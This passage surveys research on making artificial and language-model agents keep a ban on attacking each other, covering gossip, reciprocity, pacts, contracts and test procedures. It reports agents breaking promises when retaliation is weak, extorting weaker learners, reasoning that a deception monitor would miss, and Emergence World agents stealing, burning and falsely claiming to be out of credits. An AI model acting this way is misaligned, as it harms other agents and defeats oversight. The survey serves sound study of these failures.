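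Applied to attacks, stern-judging would give a bad reputation to an agent that leaves a known robber alone. Like Axelrod's metanorm, this helps deter robbers, but it requires agents to attack them under a norm meant to ban attacks. A designer could instead leave such an agent's reputation unchanged.

Stern-judging also depends on agents agreeing about who is bad. Suppose X believes that C is a robber and Y doesn't. If A attacks C, X thinks better of A and Y thinks worse of A. If B later attacks A, X and Y disagree about B too. One function of gossip is to let agents compare their judgments, which can stop such disagreements from multiplying.

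### How gossip moved the cost of a norm

The finder-keeper simulations show how useful information is to agents that follow a norm when others don't. Castelfranchi and colleagues mixed 25 norm-followers with 25 cheaters, which robbed any eater no stronger than themselves. Each norm-follower kept a list of cheaters, adding any agent that attacked it over its own food. From then on, it attacked the listed agents over any food, as a cheater would, if they were no stronger than itself.

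In another version, norm-followers also copied the lists kept by neighbours they did not believe to be cheaters. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, presents these results alongside those of the 1995 experiment, in which norm-followers kept no lists. Strength is the average at the end of a match, and attacks are totals for each half of the population.

| What norm-followers knew | Their strength | Cheaters' strength | Average of both | Their attacks | Cheaters' attacks |
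|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,634 | 5,897 | 4,266 | 2,034 | 3,168 |
| Own experience | 3,764 | 5,973 | 4,869 | 1,284 | 3,142 |
| Own experience and gossip | 4,734 | 4,968 | 4,851 | 2,031 | 2,417 |

Gossip raised the norm-followers' strength by 970 and lowered the cheaters' by 1,005. The average strength hardly changed, and the total number of attacks rose only from 4,426 to 4,448. Gossip mainly changed who robbed whom, so that the norm put cheaters at a disadvantage instead of the agents who followed it.

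A norm-follower that doesn't know who the cheaters are spares a cheater that is eating its own food, and the same cheater robs it a few turns later. With 25 norm-followers and 25 cheaters, it could take 625 robberies for every norm-follower to identify every cheater without gossip, because each would have to be robbed by each cheater. With perfect gossip, 25 robberies are enough, because one robbery exposes a cheater to everybody. The norm-followers therefore stop sparing cheaters much sooner and begin to take their food.

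Looking back on these experiments, Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017) suggest that gossip protects norm-followers, punishes cheaters and possibly also pushes cheaters to obey. The experiments could not show the last effect because the cheaters ran a fixed program and could not learn to obey. Cheaters probably attacked less often when there was gossip because the norm-followers were stronger, which left fewer eaters weak enough to attack.

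Hales rebuilt the simulation with agents that acted one at a time in random order. Gossip had almost the same effect as in the original, raising norm-followers from 2,870 to 3,880 and lowering cheaters from 5,329 to 4,317. But private memory barely helped, since norm-followers with no memory already reached 2,800. The original figures suggest that memory alone helped considerably, so its value seems to depend on details of timing. Norm-followers did not overtake cheaters in either version.

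Castelfranchi and colleagues found that when norm-followers and cheaters were equal in number, the best way to retaliate was to treat cheaters as a cheater would. In every unequal population, norm-followers did better by attacking known cheaters regardless of strength.

### What false gossip does

In these experiments, agents never lied or made mistakes. Conte and Paolucci later relaxed both assumptions. Squazzoni's *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, a review of their 2002 book of the same name, describes a new simulation in which norm-followers listed good agents as well as bad ones. A cheater that refrained from attacking only because it saw no advantage could now be mistaken for a norm-follower. Agents also made copying errors, and when two neighbours disagreed about another agent, the listener chose one of their opinions at random.

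False praise gave cheaters a considerable advantage, while false accusations did norm-followers less harm. According to Giardini and colleagues, once cheaters bluffed and favourable errors spread, norm-followers lost everything they had gained from gossip. Conte and Paolucci concluded from this that agents should pass on bad news even when it is uncertain, but good news only when it is certain.

Giving this rule to artificial agents in general would be risky, because how freely agents should pass on accusations depends on what happens to the accused. In the finder-keeper world, an agent with an undeserved bad reputation only loses the norm's protection among those who believe the rumour. It can still eat and, if it is strong enough, defend its food. In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, where an accusation could remove an agent for the rest of the run, bad agents used false reports to get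 good ones removed.

Sharing lists exposes a cheater to every norm-follower after one robbery, but it also means that one agent's error can turn them all against an honest agent. Suppose that each of 24 norm-followers has a 1 per cent chance, in every 100 turns, of wrongly listing a particular honest agent, and that nobody ever removes a name. After 2,000 turns, each has an 18 per cent chance of believing that the honest agent is a cheater. If they share every entry, the chance rises to 99 per cent.

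A designer can reduce how often the honest agent has a bad reputation by letting entries expire. If entries last 100 turns, the agent has a bad reputation about 21 per cent of the time. If agents also wait for two independent accusers, this falls to about 2 per cent. Both changes also make it easier for real cheaters to avoid a bad reputation, and two liars who work together can still get around the two-accuser rule.

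False praise is common in practice. Giardini and colleagues describe how eBay ratings lean positive because buyers and sellers are polite to each other and expect politeness in return. A seller with a long record of good ratings can then cheat for some time before its score suffers. One proposed remedy is to keep only the most recent feedback.

Fear of the agent being evaluated also causes false praise. In a simulated industrial district, firms passed on evaluations of their suppliers either under their own names or anonymously. At the same rate of cheating, product quality was higher when evaluations were anonymous and firms could not retaliate against informers. Anonymity also protects liars from retaliation, so it works best where someone can still check a report against what the accused did.

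### Judging whole groups

An agent can learn faster still if it judges strangers by the group they belong to. Hales gave every agent a visible group mark and let norm-followers keep one entry per group. A single robbery then gave the robber's whole group a bad name. These are the results with gossip:

| How agents were grouped | Norm-followers' strength | Cheaters' strength | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
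| Each judged individually | 3,880 | 4,317 | 4,379 |
| Ten groups, mixed at random | 3,820 | 4,286 | 5,244 |
| Ten groups, each all followers or all cheaters | 4,370 | 3,906 | 4,333 |
| Two groups, one of followers and one of cheaters | 4,559 | 3,730 | 4,337 |
| The same two groups with one agent from each swapped | 3,993 | 4,146 | 5,227 |

When the groups matched behaviour exactly, norm-followers finally did better than cheaters. They learned about cheaters that had not yet robbed anyone, and the larger the group, the more they learned from each robbery. But swapping one agent from each group reversed the result, although the group mark still predicted the behaviour of 48 of the 50 agents. Attacks rose to about the 5,120 that Hales counted in a population made up entirely of cheaters.

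The norm collapses much as peace does in a feud. Suppose a red agent robs a blue one. The blue agent then treats all reds as cheaters and robs an honest red, which concludes that blues are cheaters and tells its neighbours. Both accusations are permanent, so the norm soon protects nobody. An honest agent can preserve its group's reputation only by sparing agents it believes to be cheaters, and Hales's agents could not reason about that.

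Artificial agents may have better reason than people to judge by group, because robots that run the same program behave alike. But robots that share a mark, such as the manufacturer's name, may run different programs. If an owner modifies one robot, that robot is the equivalent of the swapped agent. It would be safer to attach reputation to a verified software version, especially if a single attack lowered the reputation a little instead of destroying it.

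Much of the damage in these simulations happens because agents can respond to a bad reputation only by attacking. Agents that can leave have a safer option. Giardini and colleagues report simulations of a game in which agents contribute to a common fund. Agents that heard gossip could refuse to contribute to a bad group, look for a better one, or let a leader choose the members. Cooperation was highest when agents could switch groups. In another model they describe, reputations sustained cooperation in groups of four, but less and less as groups grew, because agents in a large community know too few of the others.

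If a robot avoids a neighbour because of a false rumour, the neighbour loses a partner but has no attack to retaliate for. A designer should therefore prefer avoidance to attack wherever the robot can go elsewhere, which it can't do when both robots need the last free charging point.

### Why independent learners miss reciprocity

People wrote tit-for-tat as a short program, but agents that learn by trial and error often fail to find it, even when they meet often enough to benefit from it. Early in training, each agent's partner acts more or less at random. Against a partner that holds back half the time regardless of what the agent does, attacking earns 3 on average and holding back earns 1.5, so both agents learn to attack. Once both attack, an agent that tries holding back earns 0, so neither discovers that a different partner would have rewarded holding back.

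Reciprocity brings no immediate reward to the agent that adopts it. Suppose agent B holds back half the time at random. Agent A could do the same, or it could respond to B, holding back 90 per cent of the time after B holds back and 10 per cent of the time after B attacks. Either way, A holds back half the time overall and earns 2.25 on average, so an ordinary learner in A's position has no reason to prefer reciprocity.

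What B learns depends on whether A responds to B's behaviour. Suppose B tries holding back 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. If A ignores what B does, B's earnings fall from 2.25 to 2.10, so B learns to attack more. If A responds, B's earnings rise to 2.37, and B learns to hold back.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) built this difference into the learning process in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the partner's policy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead increases

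V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner is about to make in pursuit of its own reward. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can see that responding to its partner today will make the partner more peaceful tomorrow. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated, while independent learners mostly defected. Nobody had rewarded them for being fair.

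LOLA has to assume how the partner learns, and it looks only one step ahead. It also lets an agent exploit a simpler learner. Suppose A holds back 80 per cent of the time after B holds back and 10 per cent of the time after B attacks. B still does best by always holding back, so it learns to do so even though A attacks it in one encounter out of five. B then earns an average of 2.4 per encounter, while A earns 3.4.

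In later work, this threat helps explain why agents cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues gave agents long records of play, from which they could tell that a partner was learning and in which direction. These agents learned to extort ordinary learners, but when two of them met, each tried to shape the other's learning and they ended up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) drops the fixed assumption about how partners learn and instead trains agents against a varied mix of partners, so that they learn to identify each partner during play and adapt. Because they adapt, they can be extorted, and when two such agents put pressure on each other, they again move towards cooperation.

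These results are encouraging for pairs of agents with similar abilities, but less so where one agent learns much faster than the rest, since the weaker learners can't resist it. A designer should test a learning-aware agent against simple partners and check how often it robs them, because it may look perfectly peaceful when it plays against copies of itself.

### Reciprocity across generations

Agents can also inherit strategies from their predecessors. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of 12 language-model agents. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. The giver saw some of what the recipient had done in earlier rounds. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

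Because each gift doubled in value, c/b was 1/2, so reputation could sustain giving if agents used what they knew more than half the time. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Results for the same model also varied between runs, apparently because small differences in the first generation grew. All the models tested are now about two years old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models. The lasting finding is that a generation can look cooperative and still pass on strategies that make later generations less cooperative.

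Agents could now punish a recipient by spending resources to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents ended up richer with this option than without it, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents ended up poorer. Because survival depended on being richer than others, an agent could also improve its chances against a close rival by spending 1 unit to destroy 2 of the rival's, whether or not the rival had done anything wrong.

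In the finder-keeper simulations that Squazzoni reviews, parents passed their strategies to their children. Norm-following did not last when each generation had to find out for itself who the cheaters were, but when children also inherited their parents' knowledge of reputations, norm-followers reproduced faster than cheaters. A designer who replaces robots every year should therefore give the old robots' records to the new ones, after removing unconfirmed accusations.

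## Agreements not to attack

Agents that can exchange messages can agree not to attack each other before any attack happens. Two delivery robots, for example, could agree to take turns at the last charging point, and never to touch each other's switches, pull out each other's plugs or block the bay. Because the agreement lists the forbidden acts, both robots can recognise a breach, whereas a robot that knows only retaliation has to guess which of its acts provoked a counter-attack. The agreement can also set the consequence of a breach, such as a payment or a lost turn.

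Signing a pact doesn't remove the gain from attacking. In the Hawk-Dove game, a robot that has promised to share earns 4 instead of 2 by robbing a partner that keeps its word. A pact therefore works only if each robot prefers it to having no pact and prefers keeping it to breaking it.

### Terms that both sides accept

If winning the prize adds 4 to an agent's payoff and injury subtracts 10, two equally strong agents average 1.2 each without a norm. A pact to share the prize gives each of them 2, so both have a reason to agree to it.

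Now suppose that robot A wins 90 per cent of its fights with robot B. A fight earns A an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is more than an equal share. The table shows each robot's average payoff from a fight, and how much of the prize B could keep in a pact that A prefers to fighting.

| A's chance of winning | A expects | B expects | Most B can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | −3 | 4 |
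| 70% | −0.2 | −5.8 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.2 | −7.2 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.6 | −8.6 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 4 | −10 | 0 |

Robot A refuses an equal split if it wins more than six fights in seven. If it wins 90 per cent of fights, it would accept a pact that gives it 3 and robot B 1. This pact is unequal but stable, because neither robot could gain by starting a fight.

B's position is weaker than it appears from the table, because B loses 8.6 on average by fighting and nothing by yielding. A may therefore expect B to yield, and so take all 4 without signing an agreement. B can hold out for a share only if A believes B would fight despite the loss, for example because B's owner has installed a program that always defends itself and has shown A the code.

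The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for compromise, doesn't help B either. It picks the terms that maximise the product of the two agents' gains over what each would get without a deal. Two equal robots would get 2 each. If A and B would otherwise fight, and A gets a share x, the product is (x − 2.6) × (12.6 − x), which keeps rising until A has the whole prize. A gets everything because the formula counts B's escape from a fight as a large gain. If the robots could also transfer stored charge, A would end up with 7.6, so B would give up the prize and also give A 3.6 of its own charge to avoid the fight.

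A designer who wants fairer terms has to change what happens when there is no pact. If other agents reliably fined A 3 for attacking, A would earn 1 by robbing B and −0.4 by fighting B, so it would do better to accept an equal share.

### Pacts that players can break

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies pacts in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and nothing obliges them to do what they said. The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them two ways to make agreements about the next turn.

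One type of agreement was a peace pact, which took effect if both players proposed it. Under the pact, neither player could move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold a supply centre the other owned, or help anyone else do so. The other type was a joint plan specifying every move the two players would make. Each player could propose one plan to each rival and then choose one plan from those it had proposed or received. Two players had a deal if they chose the same plan. The agents simulated the next turn to estimate how a deal would affect each side's chance of winning.

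When agreements were binding, agents that could make peace pacts won up to 56 per cent more often than silent agents, and agents that could make joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often. Pacts helped the players who signed them but didn't necessarily make the game more peaceful, because a player that no longer has to guard one border can attack across another.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated of these "deviators" assumed its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best move in that case. Against agents that always kept their agreements, it won two to three times as often.

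The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with them. Others, the sanctioning agents, also tried to make that player lose. They chose the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning,

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20 per cent chance and the deviator 30, while another gives them 18 and 15. The scores are −10 and 3, so the agent gives up 2 points of its own chance to take 15 from the deviator. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, deviators won much less often than they did.

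The researchers optimised a deviator against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until it could gain a lot by breaking them and the other agents had become too weak to retaliate effectively.

| | Peace pacts | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage over sanctioning agents in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
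| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions made this agent keep almost all its promises, but they stopped working once its victims could no longer hurt it. A designer who measured only the share of promises kept would miss this failure, because the agent broke few promises, even though it broke them when the most was at stake. A robot that is about to leave the building, or has become much stronger than its neighbours, deserves closer watching than its record alone would justify.

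Providing this defence also lowers an agent's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite at one, because its members can gain a little by breaking agreements themselves or by no longer sanctioning others.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

If the environment can transfer rewards between agents, victims don't have to retaliate. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that specifies reward transfers between agents depending on what they do. The transfers become automatic if all the others accept; otherwise, the game continues as before. Agents can still take any action, but the contract changes the rewards they get for it.

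In the Hawk-Dove game, suppose the contract makes an attacker pay 3 to its victim. Two attackers owe each other the same amount, so their payments cancel. The agent choosing the row now earns:

| | Other attacks | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −3 | 1 |
| **Yield** | 3 | 2 |

Any payment above 2 makes yielding better whatever the other agent does, and nobody has to spend anything on punishment. But with a payment of 3, an agent earns more by being robbed than by sharing, so it might leave itself open to attack on purpose. A payment just above 2 nearly removes this temptation. Since victims profit from the payment, the contract should also rely on the environment's own record of attacks.

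Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if one agent makes the proposals and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, self-interested agents will reach the highest total reward. The proof assumes that everyone can observe the state of the game and that agents never make threats they wouldn't carry out. The proposer offers a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan as much as an agent could earn in the whole game. The contract also charges each of the other agents a signing fee equal to what that agent gains from it.

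The proposer therefore keeps the entire benefit of peace. Two equally strong Hawk-Dove agents would gain 0.8 each from a pact. Under the contract in the proof, the proposer ends up with 2.8 and the other with 1.2, which is what it had before. The right to make the offer can therefore make peace unequal even when the agents are equally strong.

The highest total reward also doesn't guarantee that nobody attacks. Robbing an agent that yields and sharing with it both produce a total of 4, so a contract in which A gives B 1.2 in exchange for the right to rob it would also satisfy the theorem. A designer who wants non-aggression therefore has to restrict which contracts agents may sign.

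Limiting the signing fee would make the terms fairer, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that this may reduce the agents' total reward. Letting agents take turns proposing contracts has a similar drawback, because an agent may use its own contract to improve its bargaining position for when the other proposes.

They tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. One test used an orchard similar to the one Perolat and colleagues studied. An agent that picked an apple with fewer than four other apples around it paid the rest of the group an amount set by the contract. A contract like this could serve as the second rule that such an orchard needs to limit the harvest once fighting no longer does.

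Agents that learned about contracts and picking at the same time often did badly in the orchard, possibly because they judged contracts before they knew how to respond to them. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, and only then let them learn which to propose and accept. Groups of four or eight agents trained this way earned at least as much as a single program trained to control every agent. With only two agents, each had so much room that they hardly interfered with each other, and agents trained without contracts did best.

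The experiment shows that contracts can prevent overharvesting, but it did not test whether they can prevent attacks, because the orchard agents had no weapon. The researchers also wrote the form of each contract and let the agents choose only the size of the payment, so a designer would still have to define what counts as an attack.

### Whether language models keep their promises

Language-model agents can negotiate in plain language, but they often break their agreements. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested models in games played only once, where each player publicly announced what it would do before acting. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. In games with two actions, they took more than 70 per cent of the opportunities to profit by breaking their word.

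A purely self-interested agent would have taken every such opportunity, since nobody could retaliate. Most of the models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. This is more worrying for a designer, because a monitor that searches the reasoning for plans to deceive would miss most breaches.

Repeated play doesn't always make promises reliable. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played the full game of Diplomacy and could talk freely. In a preliminary analysis of eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2. These figures include failures to act, so some may have been blunders. The models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack, which suggests that promises of peace were somewhat more reliable.

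Writing the agreement down as a contract doesn't guarantee that agents will keep it either. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, found that agents often violated contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to keep. The agents negotiated efficient contracts when they could predict their environment well, but often failed to when it was uncertain.

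Agreements work better when they are enforced than when they rely on the agents' goodwill. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation among six language models in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without support, the models defected throughout. Contracts with automatic payments and mediators worked best, while cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed.

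A mediator is a program that chooses an agent's action for it, according to a published plan. In the Hawk-Dove game, the plan could be to hold back if both agents delegate their choice and to attack if only one does. Two agents that delegate earn 2 each. If only one delegates, the other faces an attack and can do no better than yield and earn 0. The mediator will carry out a threat that the delegating agent might not carry out itself, as long as agents can't take back control after delegating.

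Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms, whereas the same selection pressure favours defection in an unmodified dilemma. This is encouraging for a designer who can't stop owners from choosing the programs that earn the most.

Enforceable agreements can also help agents with unequal bargaining positions. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of agents cross a board by giving up a coloured chip for each square. On some boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed its help. Suppose Red would score 70 alone, but if it uses a chip on one of Blue's squares, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75 instead of 0. Red has no reason to help for nothing, but if Blue commits to handing over 10 points at the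 end, Red gets 75 and Blue gets 65.

Without enforcement, Red has to help first and hope that Blue pays. The agents did poorly on these unequal boards, and Wyse and colleagues report that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did. But in this game the stronger player could only withhold help. At the charging point, the stronger of A and B can also threaten harm, and an enforceable contract would let it collect protection money more reliably.

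### Submitting to a common ruler

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and escape it by submitting to a sovereign who keeps the peace. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern among nine agents run by GPT-3.5. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, donate or rob. An agent facing robbery could resist, or concede and become the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection.

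In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. The table shows each activity's share of all actions before and after this happened, averaged over 85 runs that included other settings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
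| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that social contracts emerged among the agents much as Hobbes described, but the rules of the simulation explain much of this outcome. Submission was permanent, and when an agent submitted, all its subordinates passed to the new superior. Each submission therefore reduced the number of independent agents by one, and nothing could increase it again. After eight submissions one ruler was left, which would also have happened if the agents had made their decisions at random.

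The rules also account for much of the fall in violence. Subordinates could not act against their superior or resist when it robbed them. According to the instructions, robbing subordinates would bring the ruler no fame, and the ruler already controlled their property. The instructions were less clear about whether subordinates could rob each other, so the decline in robbery between them may reflect the model's own choices. Trade improved less than it appears from the table, because agents accepted about a third of offers before the change and slightly fewer afterwards.

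The prompt even included advice to submit to a robber only after losing to that robber many times. Agents had to remember their defeats to follow this advice, which probably explains why those with longer memories united sooner, while those that remembered only the latest events took more than 90 days on average.

Differences in strength were too small to make submission an obvious choice. An agent one standard deviation stronger than another won only 55 per cent of their fights. Many agents probably submitted to robbers that had been lucky, because the instructions treated past losses as a guide to future ones.

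The agents' behaviour may also reflect what GPT-3.5 learned about Hobbes in training. The instructions contained terms that Hobbes used, such as "commonwealth", "glory" and "violent death", and discussions of Hobbes are common in the kind of text used to train such models. The paper reports no test that separates the effect of this training from the effect of the agents' experience in the simulation.

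One result is evidence against the idea that the model was simply reciting Hobbes. When the researchers restricted it to its more probable answers, agents only robbed and resisted, and the move to a single ruler slowed down or never happened. If the model had been reciting Hobbes, submission should have been among its more probable answers. A better test would remove Hobbes's vocabulary, let subordinates leave, and compare the model with agents that choose at random. Until someone runs that test, the simulation is good evidence that language-model agents can follow rules of submission, but weak evidence that they would invent them.

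*MASS* (2026) describes a similar change in a different simulation, built to examine whether states need conflict to form. Agents spent about 23 per cent of their resources on conflict before governance emerged and less than 10 per cent afterwards. Like the work by Dai and colleagues, which it doesn't replicate, it compares a society only with itself at an earlier time.

The peace in *Artificial Leviathan* also falls short of a general non-aggression norm, because the ruler may take any subordinate's food or land at will. This peace resembles the pact between robots A and B when B has nothing to bargain with. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes to avoid such a ruler by having programs carry out and enforce agreements automatically, which it calls "the sword without the sovereign". Such a program could take a fine from an attacker's account, but it couldn't stop a robot's arm from reaching a switch.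 An agent that controls updates to the code could also exempt itself from the rule.

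## Testing whether the norm holds

Robots may go a week without attacks at the charging point because they follow the rule, because chargers were plentiful, because they never learned to reach a rival's switch, or because the weaker ones gave up their places before the stronger ones needed to push. To tell these explanations apart, a designer has to change the conditions that might explain the lack of attacks and then count what the agents do.

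### A test procedure

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a study of norms among language-model agents has to make the agents' expectations observable and isolate the mechanisms that shape them. For a ban on attack, a designer can do this in seven steps:

1. Check that the agents are able to attack. In a separate copy of the environment, reward or instruct them to do it and record how often they succeed.
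2. Count attacks per opportunity. An opportunity is a moment when an agent has another within reach and could gain something by attacking it. Count failed attempts as well as successful ones.
3. Repeat the whole run from the beginning several times.
4. Make the prize scarcer or more valuable, step by step, until attacks begin.
5. Add newcomers that don't know the rule, and see whether they learn it and whether the others leave them alone.
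6. Run an invasion test with agents that break the rule.
7. Remove the enforcers, and see whether attacks return and how quickly.

A designer can raise the prize for robbery to find the point at which the norm fails. Suppose other agents catch a quarter of all attackers and fine each one 10. This deters robbery when the prize is 4, but not when it is more than 5. A designer who tests only at 4 would see no attacks and not know that raising the prize by just over a quarter could start them.

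If attacks return after the enforcers leave, the norm depended on the enforcers. If attacks don't return, the agents may have another reason to hold back, or they may not have learned that attacking is now safe. A learning agent that tries an attack in 1 contest out of 100 takes 100 contests on average to make its first attack, so this step has to run for much longer than that.

A designer can also ask language-model agents how many of the others they expect to attack, and whether the others would object to an attack. The answers may show that a norm is weakening before any agent breaks it. Asking in a copy of the run is safer, because in the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues such questions changed how much the agents contributed.

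### What a record without attacks can show

If an agent attacks in a share p of its opportunities, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of seeing no attack in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a designer observes 1,000 opportunities and no attacks. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003.

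If agents have about 1,000 opportunities to attack in a test and never do, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a fleet of robots with 5,000 opportunities a day could still make 15 attacks a day. The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of opportunities without an attack, so ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 opportunities without an attack.

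The choice of opportunities matters as much as their number. If nobody wanted the prize in 990 of the 1,000, only the other ten tested the norm, and ten opportunities without an attack are consistent with a true attack rate of up to 26 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that each opportunity to attack is independent of the others, which is rarely true when agents share a world. One attack may provoke more, and an early truce may prevent many. If whole runs tend to be either peaceful or violent, the designer should count runs instead of opportunities. Ten peaceful runs are then compatible with a 26 per cent chance that the next one turns violent, and three peaceful runs with a 63 per cent chance, however many opportunities each run contained.

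### Choosing the invaders

In an invasion test with a prize of 4 and the fine described above, a lone attacker earns 4 three times out of four and loses 6 the rest of the time. Its average is 1.5, compared with 2 for the residents. Over ten contests, it still has a 24 per cent chance of earning more than the residents by luck, but the difference is clear after a few hundred.

Whether the norm holds also depends on the number of attackers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a sanction of 3 for attacking a peaceful agent, peace survives a few attackers but collapses if they make up more than half of the population. A designer who adds 5 attackers to 100 residents learns only that the norm can resist 5, and should keep adding more until the norm fails.

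Invaders that always attack are the easiest to catch, so the test should also include invaders that wait, rob only weak agents, or file false reports. The agent that Kramár and colleagues optimised for Diplomacy, for example, kept its agreements until its victims were too weak to retaliate. A more demanding test holds the residents' programs fixed and trains a newcomer to earn as much as it can among them. If the newcomer learns to live peacefully, this is much stronger evidence for the norm than the failure of a hand-written invader. It is still not proof, because more training might have uncovered a profitable attack.

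### Emergence World

The best-known test of language-model agents under an explicit ban on attack omitted most of these steps. Emergence AI's report *EMERGENCE WORLD* (May 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed agents run by all four models. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

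*Emergence World*, a longer paper by the company's researchers (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes the setup in detail. Each agent constantly lost energy and could die if it ran out. Agents started with 3 credits each, which they could spend on recharging. To earn more, they presented their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also talk, write blogs, amend the town's constitution and vote to remove one another. They had more than 120 tools, including one for punching, one for stealing up to 10 credits and one for setting a building on fire.

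The table shows the crimes that Emergence AI reported. The last column divides them by the approximate number of days that each town lasted.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 46 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (town lasted about 4 days) | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

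The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes in total as the Grok town, but the same number per day. The kinds of crime also differed. The trade publication Verdict lists 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini town, which leaves about 65 thefts. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, lists 71 thefts, 6 arsons and 106 assaults in the Grok town. Theft was therefore about four times as frequent per day among the Grok agents. A designer mainly concerned with theft would consider the Grok town worse, while one concerned with damage to buildings would consider the Gemini town worse.

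### How the crimes were counted

Akkil and colleagues counted only successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes. This leaves out threats and failed attempts, although an agent that tries and fails to rob a neighbour has still broken the norm. Their definition includes burning an empty building for no gain, which isn't aggression in the sense used here because the arsonist expects no advantage.

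The company's report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither document explains the difference. The paper also gives two figures for arsons by an agent called Flora, 28 and 56. The town was violent by any of these counts, but comparisons that depend on a few dozen crimes are unreliable.

The researchers also had a language model label every action in the five towns. Its totals were higher, at 1,018 violations for the Gemini town and 600 for the mixed one, partly because it counted attempts and later mentions of the same crime. It also sometimes flagged agents as deceptive when they had truthfully reported a theft. A designer who uses a model to count attacks should therefore check a sample of its labels against the environment's records, as Akkil and colleagues did for deception.

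That check found that agents in the Claude town had told neighbours they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the records showed they still had credits. The crime count had missed these messages. The researchers confirmed 18 of them, more than in any other town, though they came from only a handful of episodes. An agent that obtains credits this way takes from another for its own advantage, but it breaks the non-aggression norm only if the rule covers fraud as well as force.

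### What the agents' instructions encouraged

The instructions that banned violence also suggested it. Each agent had a need for "influence", and its instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, before adding that physical violence was criminal. The instructions for theft called it illegal and risky but also explained how to do it. Some roles also encouraged such behavior. The "conflict mediator" was told to create productive conflict, with physical confrontation among the suggested methods, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could.

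All five towns had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why one model committed hundreds of crimes and another none, though they may well explain why the crime rate was so high in some towns. The results show how far each model follows a ban that the same instructions partly undermine. A model that failed this test might still obey a ban stated plainly. Running the towns again without the encouragement would be an easy way to settle the question.

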